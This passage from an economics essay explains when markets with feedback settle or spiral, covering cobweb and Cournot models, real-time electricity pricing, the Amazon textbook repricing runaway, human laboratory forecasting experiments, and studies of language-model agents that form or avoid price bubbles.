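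Nerlove also estimated this model with American data from 1909 to 1932. The markets for cotton and corn appeared stable, but the market for wheat did not. Nerlove found the wheat result hard to believe and suggested that the market might be unstable only within a range of prices, because buyers would respond more strongly if the price fell far enough.

John Muth went further in 1961 and assumed rational expectations, meaning that farmers forecast prices as well as anyone could from the market's supply and demand curves. If the only disturbances are random shocks that are independent from year to year, such as the weather, farmers always expect the equilibrium price and plant accordingly. A bad harvest raises that year's price but doesn't affect the next year's planting. The cobweb disappears however steep the supply curve is, but farmers need to know the curves and trust that other farmers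 know them too.

How agents forecast also affects whether a market settles. If farmers expect part of the latest price change to continue, a cobweb market with a loop gain of −0.8 stops settling once they add more than an eighth of that change to their forecast. With a loop gain of +0.8, agents could add up to 1.25 times the change, so at this strength the limit on trend-following is a tenth as high under substitutes as under complements. Expecting part of the change to reverse helps the cobweb market settle. If farmers subtract a quarter of the change, even the market with a loop gain of −1.2 settles.

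These results count against the hypothesis that the environment matters more than the agents. In a single wheat market with the same negative sign and a loop gain of −1.2 throughout, prices swing ever more widely if farmers base their planting on last year's price, settle almost at once if they adjust planting only halfway toward the level that price implies, and never form a cobweb if they have rational expectations.

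### How many firms is too many?

Whether a market settles can also depend on the number of agents. In 1960 Reghinos Theocharis analysed firms that sell identical goods, choose quantities and face linear demand and constant costs. Each firm's best response falls by half a unit for every unit the others add. With n firms, each has n − 1 rivals, so the loop gain is −(n − 1)/2.

The table uses a market in which each firm's best output is 12 units minus half of its rivals' combined output. All the firms start 1 unit above equilibrium and adjust fully to their rivals' output at the same time.

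| Firms | Loop gain | Output per firm in the first four rounds | Speed needed to settle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −0.5 | 9, 7.5, 8.25, 7.88 | Any |
| 3 | −1 | 7, 5, 7, 5 | Below 1 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 5.8, 3.3, 7.05, 1.43 | Below 0.8 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 3.18, 0, 12, 0 | Below 0.36 |

Output converges with two firms and cycles forever with three. With four, the swings in output grow at first, but output can't be negative, so the firms soon settle into a cycle too, each alternating between 0 and 12 units.

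With n firms, the speed limit in this market is 4/(n + 1), so a hundred firms would each have to close less than 4% of the gap in each round. Software that works well in a market with a few competitors could therefore destabilise a larger one without any change to its code.

*Theocharis Problem Reconsidered in Differentiated Oligopoly* (Matsumoto and Szidarovszky, 2014) extends the analysis to products that are not identical. The parameter γ measures how closely the products compete for buyers, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. The loop gain in quantities becomes −(n − 1)γ/2, so the swings die out if the number of firms, n, is below 1 + 2/γ. If γ is 0.5, they die out with four firms but not with six. Franklin Fisher showed in 1961 that rising marginal costs also make the swings more likely to die out, because a firm responds less to its rivals when each extra unit costs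 more to make than the last.

If the same firms choose prices instead, the loop gain is (n − 1)γ/(2 + 2(n − 2)γ). This never exceeds one half, so price competition is stable for any number of firms, as Matsumoto and Szidarovszky found. For ten firms with γ at 0.5, the loop gain is −2.25 in quantities and +0.45 in prices. Switching from quantities to prices would stabilize this market by making the feedback five times weaker. The change of sign is not the cause, since a loop gain of −0.45 would be just as stable.

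They also studied goods that buyers use together, for which γ is negative and firms' quantities are strategic complements. This case tests the loop gain rule. Letting firms adjust continuously, in tiny steps, makes quantity-setting stable for any number of firms when the goods compete for buyers, but when buyers use the goods together, the market is still unstable above the same number of firms.

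Theocharis's limit of three also depends on all the firms using the same decision rule. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) treats the limit as a special case of a model in which firms can switch between rules, for example between responding to last round's output and forming rational expectations. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) found that if firms use different rules, adding competitors can make a market stable under a wider range of conditions.

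The number of agents matters in some markets but not in others. When agents set quantities, their overreactions add up, so ten agents move total output more than two do. In the forecasting markets, the price depends on the average forecast, so the loop gain is the same for six forecasters as for six thousand.

### Electricity users who respond automatically

Electricity grids have a similar problem when many users respond to the same price. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) models a grid that passes wholesale prices straight to consumers. Every five minutes, the grid operator predicts demand, usually by assuming it will equal the latest demand, and sets the price at the cost of producing one more unit. Consumers or their devices then decide how much to use. Their choices are strategic substitutes because when others use more, the price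 rises and each consumer does best to use less.

This is the cobweb model with buyers and sellers swapped. Demand now responds to an old price, so the loop gain is the slope of demand divided by the slope of supply, the inverse of the cobweb ratio. The first wheat market, which was stable with a loop gain of −0.8, would have a loop gain of −1.25 here, and its price swings would grow. The same supply and demand curves can produce a stable or an unstable market, depending on which side reacts late.

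Roozbehani and colleagues proved that the market is stable if consumers always respond to price less strongly, in percentage terms, than producers do. Even then, random changes in demand cause bigger swings the closer the two responses are in strength. Their upper limit on volatility increases fivefold as consumers' response rises from 50% to 90% of producers'.

Participation in real-time pricing matters for the same reason as the number of firms. In one of their examples, the loop gain is −2 when all demand responds to the price. Demand that ignores the price weakens the feedback, and the market becomes stable once it makes up more than half of the total. A small trial could therefore go well even if the market would be unstable with everyone taking part.

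They also simulated 24 hours on a grid with an average demand of about 4 gigawatts. When fixed demand was only 7.5% of its original level and production costs rose steeply with output, prices were 51 times as volatile as without real-time pricing. When fixed demand stayed at 70% of its original level and costs rose less steeply, prices were 2.3 times as volatile. The simulated grid was simplified, with no congested power lines or limits on generating capacity, so these numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts for a real grid.

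Slowing the operator's reactions also had limits in the simulations. The operator can react more gradually by predicting demand from an average of past periods. This could stabilise the market after small disturbances when consumers responded up to about three times as strongly as producers. But when they responded more than 1.05 times as strongly, there were some starting points from which averaging could not bring prices back. The loop gain rule assumes straight-line responses, while real supply and demand curves can be much steeper far from equilibrium than near it.

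### Taking turns

The outputs of Theocharis's four firms move further from equilibrium each round because the firms all respond at once. Each assumes the others will keep their output unchanged, so all four correct the same excess. If they take turns, each firm sees the earlier firms' changes before it moves. Starting from 5.8 units each, they produce 3.3, 4.55, 5.18 and 5.49 after one round of turns. After three rounds, all four are within 0.2 of the equilibrium of 4.8. Taking turns stabilizes output even though each firm still moves all the way to its best response.

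The reason is that this market is a potential game, a type of game that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described in 1996. In a potential game, when one agent alone changes its action, a single function of everyone's actions changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. Here the function is 24 times total output, minus the sum of the squared outputs, minus the sum of the products of each pair of firms' outputs. It equals 220.4 when all four firms produce 5.8 units and peaks at 230.4 when they all produce 4.8.

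If one firm alone cuts its output from 5.8 to 3.3, its profit and the function both rise by 6.25. Firms that take turns therefore always raise the function, and they cannot cycle because returning to an earlier point would lower it. If all four firms cut to 3.3 together, they overshoot the function's maximum, and its value falls to 207.9.

Dubey, Haimanko and Zapechelnyuk, in *Strategic complements and substitutes, and potential games*, showed that games of complements or substitutes have a looser kind of potential if each agent responds only to an aggregate of the others' actions, such as their total. Several ways of adjusting then lead to an equilibrium. *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* describes a wider class of games, in which an agent's best response can rise with another's action in some circumstances and fall in others. If the agents in such a game have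 finitely many actions and take turns switching to a best response whenever it improves their payoff, they always reach an equilibrium. The timing of moves can therefore guarantee that agents in these games settle, even if nobody knows the sign.

The order of turns often doesn't matter either. In *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018), agents who respond one at a time converge in any order, as long as everyone eventually gets a turn. Agents who respond simultaneously may not converge. Without a potential, the order can determine whether agents reach an equilibrium. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (2021) considers all games with a given number of players and actions. As games get larger, the share in which a fixed rotation leads to a pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) approaches zero. With a random order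 and more than two players, agents reach a pure equilibrium in almost every large game that has one.

Adding agents can make simultaneous moves more stable. In *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) proved that two players with many actions soon fall into a two-step cycle when they respond at the same time. In their simulations, groups of three or more usually reached an equilibrium quickly. Theocharis found the opposite pattern, in which two firms settle but larger groups do not. Payoffs in the random games have no consistent sign, so there is no reason to expect the players' overreactions to add up in one direction.

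Taking turns does not make every market stable. Neary's ring of three agents has strategic substitutes, but the agents cycle even when they move one at a time. Each agent responds to one particular neighbour, so the results for agents that respond to a total don't apply. With strong complements, agents that take turns still move away from equilibrium until they reach a limit.

### A book about flies for $23.7 million

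Two booksellers on Amazon produced a runaway price in April 2011. A colleague of the biologist Michael Eisen went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, and found two new copies on sale, the cheaper for $1,730,045.91. Fifteen used copies were available from $35.54. Eisen describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how he checked the page every day until he understood the pattern.

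A seller called profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The two factors multiply to 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a day. At that rate, a price of $135 passes $23 million in 51 days. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone noticed, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97.

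The sellers were already taking turns, and repricing once a week would have slowed the climb to about a year without stopping it. Neither seller's rule was a best response. Almost nobody would pay millions for a textbook with used copies on sale for $35.54, and a seller that cared about profit would have cut its price long before. In the two-firm pricing market, the best response rises by only a quarter of any increase in the rival's price. Prices on Amazon kept climbing because the sellers' rules reacted to each other's prices far more strongly than their real incentives justified, so this was a failure of agent design.

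Each seller's rule made sense on its own. Eisen suspected that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else, while bordeebook had none and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in. To cover that purchase, bordeebook had to charge more than profnath. Because profnath undercut bordeebook by 0.17%, any bordeebook markup above about 0.17% would make both prices keep rising.

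## Why did people in laboratories show the opposite pattern?

In the best-known laboratory markets, people did the opposite of what the theory of supermodular games might suggest. They settled within about ten rounds when their forecasts were strategic substitutes, but when the forecasts were complements, prices wandered or stuck at the wrong level. The theorems and the experiments can both be right, because the theorems concern where sensible learners end up, while the experiments mostly measured how quickly people correct a shared mistake.

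### Six forecasters and one price

*Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004) describes the main experiment, which took place in Amsterdam in February 2003. In it, 78 people, mostly students, forecast the price of a single product for 50 periods. They worked in 13 groups of six, seven with positive feedback and six with negative feedback. Prices followed the two rules described earlier, which have loop gains of +20/21 and −20/21 and an equilibrium at 60, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

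The participants knew whether higher forecasts would raise or lower the price, but they didn't know the formula and couldn't see one another's forecasts. A perfect forecast earned half a euro, and the payment shrank with the square of the error until it reached zero at an error of 7.

With negative feedback, prices jumped around at first, but in most groups they settled close to 60 well before the tenth period. With positive feedback, none of the seven groups converged to 60. Anufriev, Hommes and Philipse (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Markets*, reanalysed the data and showed that the price swung slowly up and down in four of these groups. In the other three, the price was stable over the last 30 periods but at the wrong level, with 60 outside the range of prices.

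The opening price seems to have mattered under positive feedback. All three quiet groups started within 20 of equilibrium, while prices swung widely in both groups that started further away.

### A mistake that everyone shares

Suppose all six people forecast 81, which is 21 too high. Under positive feedback the price is 80, so each person is off by 1 and earns 49 cents out of a possible 50. Under negative feedback the price is 40, so each is off by 41 and earns nothing.

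If everyone's forecast is d above equilibrium, it misses the price by d/21 in the positive market and 41d/21 in the negative one. People in the positive market therefore get almost no sign that they are far from equilibrium. If they all forecast 70, the price averages 69.52, and the error of 0.48 costs each of them less than a quarter of a cent per period. The error is also about the size of the random shocks, so they would have trouble noticing it. This probably explains the three quiet groups.

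The payments fit this account, since almost everyone in both kinds of market earned close to the maximum, according to Heemeijer and colleagues. People in the positive-feedback markets also agreed sooner, in most groups after a single period, but on prices some way from 60. One person's wild forecast affected the price and other people's forecasts much more than it did under negative feedback.

Even identical forecasters would have produced part of the difference if they adjusted cautiously. Suppose everyone's forecast starts 21 too high and moves three quarters of the way to the latest price each period. After ten periods, the forecasts are off by 0.01 in the negative market and 14.6 in the positive one. The negative market's faster convergence therefore depends on how people forecast as well as on the sign of the feedback.

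### Trend followers

Many people forecast by extending the latest price change. Suppose everyone forecasts the last price plus b times the last change. Anufriev and colleagues calculated that the negative market then settles only if b is below 0.025, compared with 1.05 for the positive market.

The limit is so low under negative feedback because the price tends to alternate above and below 60. If the price is x below 60 in one period and x above it in the next, the last change is 2x, so trend followers forecast 60 + (1 + 2b)x. The next price is then (20/21)(1 + 2b)x below 60, which is further from 60 than the last price if b is more than 1/40. Under positive feedback the price drifts rather than alternates, so each change is small compared with the distance from 60, and extrapolating it destabilizes the price less.

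The forecasts of about half the participants fit a simple rule that included a trend. In the positive markets, 15 of the 21 such participants gave significant weight to the trend, with b between 0.28 and 0.97. In the negative markets, only 3 of 19 did, and two of those expected price changes to reverse.

All the weights from the positive markets are below 1.05, so those markets should eventually settle. But if everyone used a b of 0.97, each full swing would take about 29 periods, and the swings would shrink by only 4% per period. A 50-period experiment would show fewer than two full swings.

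People could learn from their errors which rule to use. Suppose the price in a positive market has just risen from 70 to 72 and nearly everyone expects 74. The next price is about 73.3, so trend followers are wrong by 0.7, and anyone who repeated the last price is wrong by 1.3. Following the trend works because the others are doing it too. Suppose instead that the price in a negative market has risen from 58 to 62 and nearly everyone expects 66. The next price is about 54.3, so trend followers are wrong by 11.7, and anyone who repeated the last price is wrong by only 7.7.

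To test whether such learning could explain the results, Anufriev and colleagues simulated forecasters who switch between two rules based on the rules' recent accuracy. One rule follows the trend with a b of 1, and the other moves the previous forecast three quarters of the way to the latest price. With the same settings in both markets, nearly all forecasters immediately dropped the trend rule under negative feedback, and the price settled close to 60. Under positive feedback, most forecasters used the trend rule from the start, and with random shocks the price kept swinging.

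The sign of the feedback affected prices partly by determining which forecasting rule earned more, so similar people ended up using different rules. This makes it harder to separate the effect of the environment from that of agent design. Agents that can't change their rule would not adapt in this way, so a market with negative feedback would never settle if it were full of agents that always follow trends, however much they lost.

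Trend-following can also produce runaway prices. In *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games*, Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008) describe earlier markets where prices reached almost 16 times their equilibrium value before crashing. The loop gain in those markets was also 20/21, but people had to forecast two periods ahead. Someone who expects the last price change to repeat each period therefore adds it twice, so b is 2, far above the limit of 1.05. This may be why prices exploded in those markets but only wandered in the main experiment.

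### Setting prices after a shock

A similar difference appeared when people set prices instead of forecasting them. In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, Fehr and Tyran (2007) put 76 students in groups of four. In each of 30 periods, each student chose a price from 1 to 30, and the best choice depended on the average price of the other three. Over most of the range, the best response rose one for one with that average in ten groups and fell one for one in the other nine. Close to equilibrium, it did not change with the average in either kind of group. Both kinds had the same equilibrium prices, equilibrium payoffs and penalty for missing the best response.

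After 15 periods, the experimenters halved the amount of money in the game, which cut the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5. They announced this to everyone, handed out new payoff tables and gave the students time to study them. If everyone had been fully rational, all prices would have moved to the new equilibrium immediately.

| After the money supply halved | Complements | Substitutes |
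| --- | --- | --- |
| Average price in the first period, relative to equilibrium | +6.6 | −1.2 |
| Average forecast of others' prices in the first period, relative to equilibrium | +8.0 | +0.9 |
| Players exactly at equilibrium in the first period | 23% | 67% |
| Players exactly at equilibrium in the third period | 28% | 92% |
| Periods in which the average price was significantly off equilibrium | 8 | 0 |

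After the shock, more than 80% of the students' choices were exact best responses to their own forecasts, so the difference between complements and substitutes came from the forecasts. Many students expected the others to stay near the old prices under complements, but few did under substitutes. As in the forecasting markets, a shared mistake leads to large errors only under substitutes. If all four players expect the old prices to continue, each is wrong by only 2 under complements but by 22 to 24 under substitutes.

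Simulations by Fehr and Tyran suggest that having complements rather than substitutes does not by itself slow adjustment. When all four simulated players expected last period's prices to continue, full adjustment took 12 periods in both cases. When one of the four correctly anticipated the others, adjustment took 3 periods under substitutes but 11 under complements, which fits their argument about the influence of a few rational people.

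But this can't be the whole explanation, because the students also forecast better under substitutes. After the shock, 49% of them had rational expectations under substitutes, compared with 26% under complements. The simulation that best matched actual prices had one backward-looking player out of four under substitutes, and all four under complements.

The format of the payoff tables also affected how long prices stayed off equilibrium under complements. In the main experiment, students had to divide the payoffs in the table by the others' average price to find their real earnings. When the tables showed real earnings directly, prices under complements were significantly off equilibrium for four periods instead of eight. Under substitutes, prices were never significantly off equilibrium with either kind of table.

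*The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) argues that the payoff tables also contained focal points, entries that stood out and attracted players, and that these influenced the difference between complements and substitutes. In new experiments with altered focal points, the difference in initial price adjustment was 59% smaller. The paper attributes the remaining difference to players seeing fewer strategies as viable under substitutes.

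This objection is serious because it suggests that more than half of the initial difference came from the payoff tables. But it doesn't remove the effect, and the forecasting experiment found the same pattern without a table of payoffs for each combination of prices. Also, half of the students who played with complements and had a new equilibrium price of 11 charged exactly 21 in the first period after the shock. A focal point could explain this bunching, but 21 was also the best response for any of them who expected the others to keep their old prices.

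Cooperation can slow adjustment further. In early trials, Fehr and Tyran used a more ordinary pricing game, in which everyone could earn more by colluding than in equilibrium. After the shock, players tried hard to collude, which kept prices from adjusting. Being willing to cooperate if others do acts like extra complementarity, because it gives each player another reason to match the others' prices. Fehr and Tyran removed this motive from the final experiment by making the equilibrium the best outcome for everyone. Most real sellers would earn more if they all charged higher prices, so their prices might fall even more slowly than the students' did.

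### Weaker complements

Positive feedback doesn't always prevent people from reaching equilibrium. In one laboratory game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. The best guess rises with other people's guesses, yet groups typically converge to the equilibrium of 0 within four or five rounds. To find out why the forecasting markets behaved so differently, Sonnemans and Tuinstra changed the positive-feedback market step by step to resemble the guessing game, and ran each version with six groups of six people.

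| Loop gain | Payment | Did people know the formula? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | Best forecast wins 3 euros | No | No quick convergence |
| 0.95 | Best forecast wins 3 euros | Yes | No quick convergence |
| 0.67 | Depends on accuracy | Yes | All six groups converged quickly |

The results differed because weaker feedback made shared mistakes reduce people's pay by more. When the loop gain is two thirds and everyone's forecast is 21 away from the equilibrium price, the actual price is 14 away in the same direction. Each forecast therefore misses the actual price by 7, which is just enough to reduce the payment to zero. In the market with stronger feedback, the same mistake reduced the payment by about one cent.

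Prizes for the best forecast made the strong markets worse. Of the 72 people who competed for them, 32 submitted at least one wildly inaccurate forecast, in some cases as high as 1,000. But the strong markets weren't converging even before those forecasts. In the weak market, one person submitted such a forecast halfway through, and the price returned to equilibrium within a few periods.

Complements therefore performed poorly in the main experiment because they were so strong that almost any shared forecast nearly came true, not because complements always perform poorly. When feedback is weaker, its sign still somewhat affects how fast play converges. Sonnemans and Tuinstra cite an experiment in which guessing games converged faster with negative feedback than with positive feedback.

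Feedback in speculative markets is likely to be strong. In the asset market behind these experiments, the loop gain is 1/(1 + r), where r is the interest rate per period. A rate of 5% gives 20/21, and the rate must reach 50% before the loop gain falls to 2/3. Interest over a day or a week is tiny, so if traders care only about the next day's or week's price, the loop gain is very close to one.

Negative feedback in one part of a market can offset some of the positive feedback in another. *When speculators meet constructors* (Bao and Hommes, 2015) reports laboratory experiments on housing, which has both kinds. Speculators who expect high prices buy, which pushes prices up, while builders who expect high prices build more, which pushes them down. If speculators contribute a loop gain of 0.95 and builders contribute −0.28, the total is 0.67. All six of Sonnemans and Tuinstra's groups settled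 when the loop gain was 0.67. How readily builders respond could therefore matter as much as how speculators behave.

### Do the experiments contradict the theorems?

The positive forecasting market is a supermodular game with one equilibrium, 60, so adaptive forecasters must eventually reach it. But this can take much longer than 50 periods. If forecasts can initially be anything from 0 to 100, 50 rounds of eliminating unjustifiable forecasts still leave everything from 54.8 to 63.5. Getting within 1 of equilibrium takes 84 rounds, and each round can last many periods. Trend followers aren't adaptive, so they may never converge.

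The theory predicts no difference in stability between complements and substitutes in this pair of markets. Elimination works at much the same pace under negative feedback as under positive feedback, because the loop gain is the same size. The difference in the experiments came from features that the theory leaves out: cautious adjustment, trend-following and the penalty for shared mistakes.

Bigger groups, which leave the loop gain unchanged here, don't seem to help people converge. Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2024) note in *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles* that bubbles have appeared in laboratory markets with up to 100 participants. Running markets for longer helps somewhat. They ran asset markets with positive feedback for about 150 periods, three times the usual length. When people had 25 seconds for each forecast, the price rose above 500 at some point in nine of 12 markets,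 although the equilibrium was 126.40. The bubbles shrank over time and prices tended to converge, as the theorem would suggest for people who gradually stop following trends. But some markets became unstable again after seeming to settle.

Giving people less time to think had a larger effect. In 19 markets where people had six seconds per forecast, the price was above 500 in only five periods in total. People in a hurry tended to base their forecasts on the last price alone, which kept trends from reinforcing themselves. Some bubbles appeared later in these markets, perhaps because people got used to the pace and began to forecast that trends would continue. Strictly speaking, the time limit was part of the environment, but it didn't change the sign or strength of the feedback. It made prices more stable by changing how people forecast.

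## Do language models repeat the laboratory pattern?

Language models repeat only part of the pattern. Like people, two older models followed price trends under positive feedback and ignored them under negative feedback. But whether the price settled also depended on the model and its memory. Most tests of newer models have used only positive feedback. In those tests, some models kept the price at equilibrium throughout, while others drove it to about 16 times that level.

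### Two older models under both signs

*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Marco Pangallo and Cars Hommes, comes closest to a proper test of the hypothesis because it varies both the sign of the feedback and the agents. In each run, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 replaced the students in one of the two Amsterdam forecasting markets and made 50 forecasts. Their instructions closely followed the students' and explained whether higher forecasts would raise or lower the price. The experiment ran in March and April 2024 with models that are long out of date, so it is better evidence of what can affect stability than of how current agents behave.

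The agents also differed in memory and temperature. Every agent saw all past prices and its own past forecasts, but memory determined whether it could reread one, three or five of its previous answers, including the reasoning. Temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0.

| Agents | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | Settled within about 10 periods | Swung around 60 or settled away from it |
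| GPT-3.5, memory 3 | Settled after about 25 periods | Large, slow swings |
| GPT-4, memory 3 or 5 | Settled within 10 to 15 periods | Settled quickly, slightly above 60 |
| GPT-4, memory 1 | Did not settle | Did not settle |

The sign of the feedback most clearly affected how the models forecast. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated how much weight each agent gave to the latest price change. For people, the average was 0.67 under positive feedback and zero under negative feedback. At almost every setting, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also gave it a positive weight under positive feedback and a weight close to zero under negative feedback. GPT-4's weights were close to people's, and GPT-3.5's were higher than people's. Each model therefore used different forecasting rules in the two markets, which supports the hypothesis.

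The sign of the feedback had a less consistent effect on the price. It determined whether the price settled with GPT-3.5, but with GPT-4 the price settled under both signs if the model could reread three answers, and under neither if it could reread only one. Under positive feedback, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 changed the price path as much as reversing the sign did for GPT-3.5. Temperature had less effect than the number of answers the model could reread.

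GPT-4 probably settled slightly above 60 for the same reason as the quiet student groups, since positive feedback barely penalizes a small shared error. GPT-3.5 settled slowly under negative feedback because its forecasts stayed close to the last price.

Randomness in a single agent could also reverse a market's price trend. In one positive-feedback run with GPT-3.5, the price had been climbing for a long time when one agent wrote that it expected a further rise but gave a forecast 2.5 lower than its previous one. The price stopped rising, and within a few periods the agents were lowering their forecasts as it fell.

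### Fifteen models under positive feedback

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) kept the feedback positive and varied the language model. They used the laboratory market in which people had to forecast two periods ahead and had produced enormous bubbles. The price is the average forecast plus 3, divided by 1.05, so the loop gain is again 20/21 and the equilibrium is again 60. That equilibrium is also the asset's fundamental price, the value of its future dividends, because the asset pays 3 per period on average and the interest rate is 5%. The instructions included the average dividend and the interest rate but not the pricing formula.

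Six copies of one model forecast the price for 50 periods. A cap of 1,000 on forecasts kept the price below 956, but agents learned about the cap only if they tried to exceed it. Saxena and colleagues counted a run as a bubble if the price stayed above 300 for at least three consecutive periods. They classed an agent as biased if its forecasts differed systematically from the prices that followed.

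| Forecasters | Runs with a bubble | Average price | Average peak price | Biased agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 430 | 913 | 83% |
| OLMO-Think | 17 of 17 | 425 | 954 | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 255 | 919 | 75% |
| People | 5 of 6 | 204 | 790 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 187 | 428 | 40% |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 145 | 810 | 22% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0 of 6 | 76 | 95 | 100% |
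| OLMO-Instruct | 0 of 20 | 68 | 77 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 20 | 65 | 78 | 98% |
| R1-Qwen | 0 of 17 | 65 | 73 | 79% |
| R1-Llama | 0 of 19 | 61 | 67 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 6 | 60 | 66 | 81% |
| Gemma | 0 of 18 | 58 | 61 | 94% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 of 6 | 61 | 61 | 25% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 6 | 60 | 60 | 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0 of 6 | 60 | 60 | 0% |

Five models formed bubbles, and the last three in the table stayed at or very near 60. Most agents from the other seven models were biased, but their markets were not very unstable, since the highest average peak among them was only 95.

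The sign and strength of feedback were the same in all these markets, so they couldn't have predicted which ones would form bubbles. Knowing who made the model wouldn't have helped much either. OLMO-Think and OLMO-Instruct are the same size and come from the same research institute, but one model's markets formed a bubble in every run and the other's never did.

Qwen3-14B came closest to people in how often it formed bubbles and how large they were, but its bubbles rose faster and fell more slowly. They took about 7 periods to reach their peak and 9 more to lose half their height, compared with 16 and 3 for people.

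Saxena and colleagues varied temperature and memory for three models, and neither made much difference. Gemini-3-Flash always forecast 60, OLMO-Instruct never formed a bubble, and Qwen3-14B formed one in 56 of 58 runs. Memory had been decisive for GPT-4 two years earlier, so a setting that stabilises one model may have no effect on another.

### Why do some models inflate bubbles?

Small differences in forecasting can have large effects in this market because its feedback is strong. Suppose the price has just risen from 63.49 to 67.47. If all six agents forecast the latest price plus the latest change, the price peaks at 77 and comes back down. If they add the change twice, to carry the trend two periods ahead, the price passes 360 within six periods. Only the second rule adds more than the limit of 1.05 times the latest change.

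Saxena and colleagues measured how aggressively models extrapolate by showing each one the same gently accelerating prices and asking for a forecast. They also ranked the models on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning. Models with low scores and cautious forecasts didn't form bubbles, while most of those with the highest scores worked out the fundamental price and used it. Bubbles came from models in the middle that could project an accelerating trend and acted on it.

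The agents' written explanations mostly fit this account. In runs with bubbles, agents often extrapolated along a curve and seldom mentioned a fundamental price. GPT-4.1 was an exception because it used curves but moderated its forecasts as the price rose.

These are only correlations across 15 models, but two experiments on Qwen3-14B provide stronger evidence. Users can turn off the reasoning this model writes before answering. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning on. None formed in the 40 runs with it off, although 90% of the agents in those runs were still biased.

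The second experiment left reasoning off and changed the prompt to ask the model to look for curved trends such as exponential growth. Bubbles then formed in 52% of 40 runs. The new prompt also told the model to think step by step, which may have restored some of the missing reasoning. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt could have had such side effects.

Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-14B changed a market that never formed bubbles into one that always did, even though the environment stayed the same. This contradicts the strong form of the hypothesis, in which the sign determines the path whatever the agents' design. It is also a reason not to assume that more reasoning makes agents safer. Reasoning allowed the model to make more ambitious extrapolations, but didn't lead it to the fundamental price.

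The best models may be stable partly because of their training data. The original experiment dates from 2008, and o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could all identify it from the instructions. Gemini-2.5-Flash could only describe its main result. All three models that stayed near 60 therefore knew something about the experiment.

Such knowledge doesn't guarantee stability, since o3 formed a bubble in every run. An agent that has never heard of the experiment can also calculate the fundamental price by dividing 3 by 0.05. But the fundamental value of most real assets is harder to calculate, so these models might be less stable in real markets.

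### When different models share a market

Most of the models behaved consistently in markets with copies of themselves. To test how different models behave together, Saxena and colleagues put six in one market: two that had always formed bubbles (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think), two that had stayed near 60 (Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini) and two that had done neither (R1-Llama and Gemma). They ran this market 50 times.

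Bubbles formed in 26 runs. In six of those, the price was fairly calm for the first 25 periods, half the run, before the bubble formed. In 15 runs the price barely moved, and in the other nine it moved noticeably without forming a bubble.

Runs at the same temperature used the same environment and agents and differed only in their random seed. Bubbles formed in 11 of 20 runs at a temperature of 0.3 and in 7 of 17 at 0.7, so the lower temperature didn't make the outcome more predictable. Even someone who knew the sign and strength of the feedback and the exact model behind every agent couldn't have reliably predicted whether a bubble would form in this market.

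Two bubble-prone agents probably couldn't have caused this on their own. If those two forecast the last price plus twice the latest price change, and the other four always forecast 60, the four steady agents weaken the feedback enough that disturbances die out. With this rule, the price diverges only if at least four of the six agents follow the trend.

The price went well above 650, which could not have happened if the steadier models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, had always forecast 60. They must therefore have raised their forecasts too.

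Agents earned more points by forecasting close to the others than by forecasting the fundamental price. Each agent could earn up to 1,300 points per period, and earned nothing if its forecast missed the price by 7 or more. Suppose five agents forecast 80 and the sixth forecasts the fundamental price of 60. The price is then 75.87, so the five earn 848 points each and the sixth earns nothing. The sixth agent's best response is a forecast close to 80, as we would expect with strategic complements.

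To observe this adaptation more closely, Saxena and colleagues put a single Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following trends. Bubbles formed in every run, but their shape depended on the sixth agent:

| Sixth agent | Periods for the bubble to reach its peak | Periods to lose half its height | Sixth agent's points per period |
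| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 | 536 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 | Not reported |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 | 320 |

GPT-5 Mini shifted gradually from the fundamental price to the trend by blending the two, which slowed the bubble. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict the other agents' forecasts and set its own accordingly. It earned more than the Qwen3-14B agents, which averaged 388 points in its markets, but it made prices rise and fall faster. Under positive feedback, an agent that correctly anticipates the others' forecasts pushes the price further in the same direction.

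Gemini-3-Flash also had the advantage of some prior information about the experiment. Its output sometimes mentioned the pricing formula, which wasn't in the instructions, while Qwen3-14B's output showed no sign of familiarity with the experiment.

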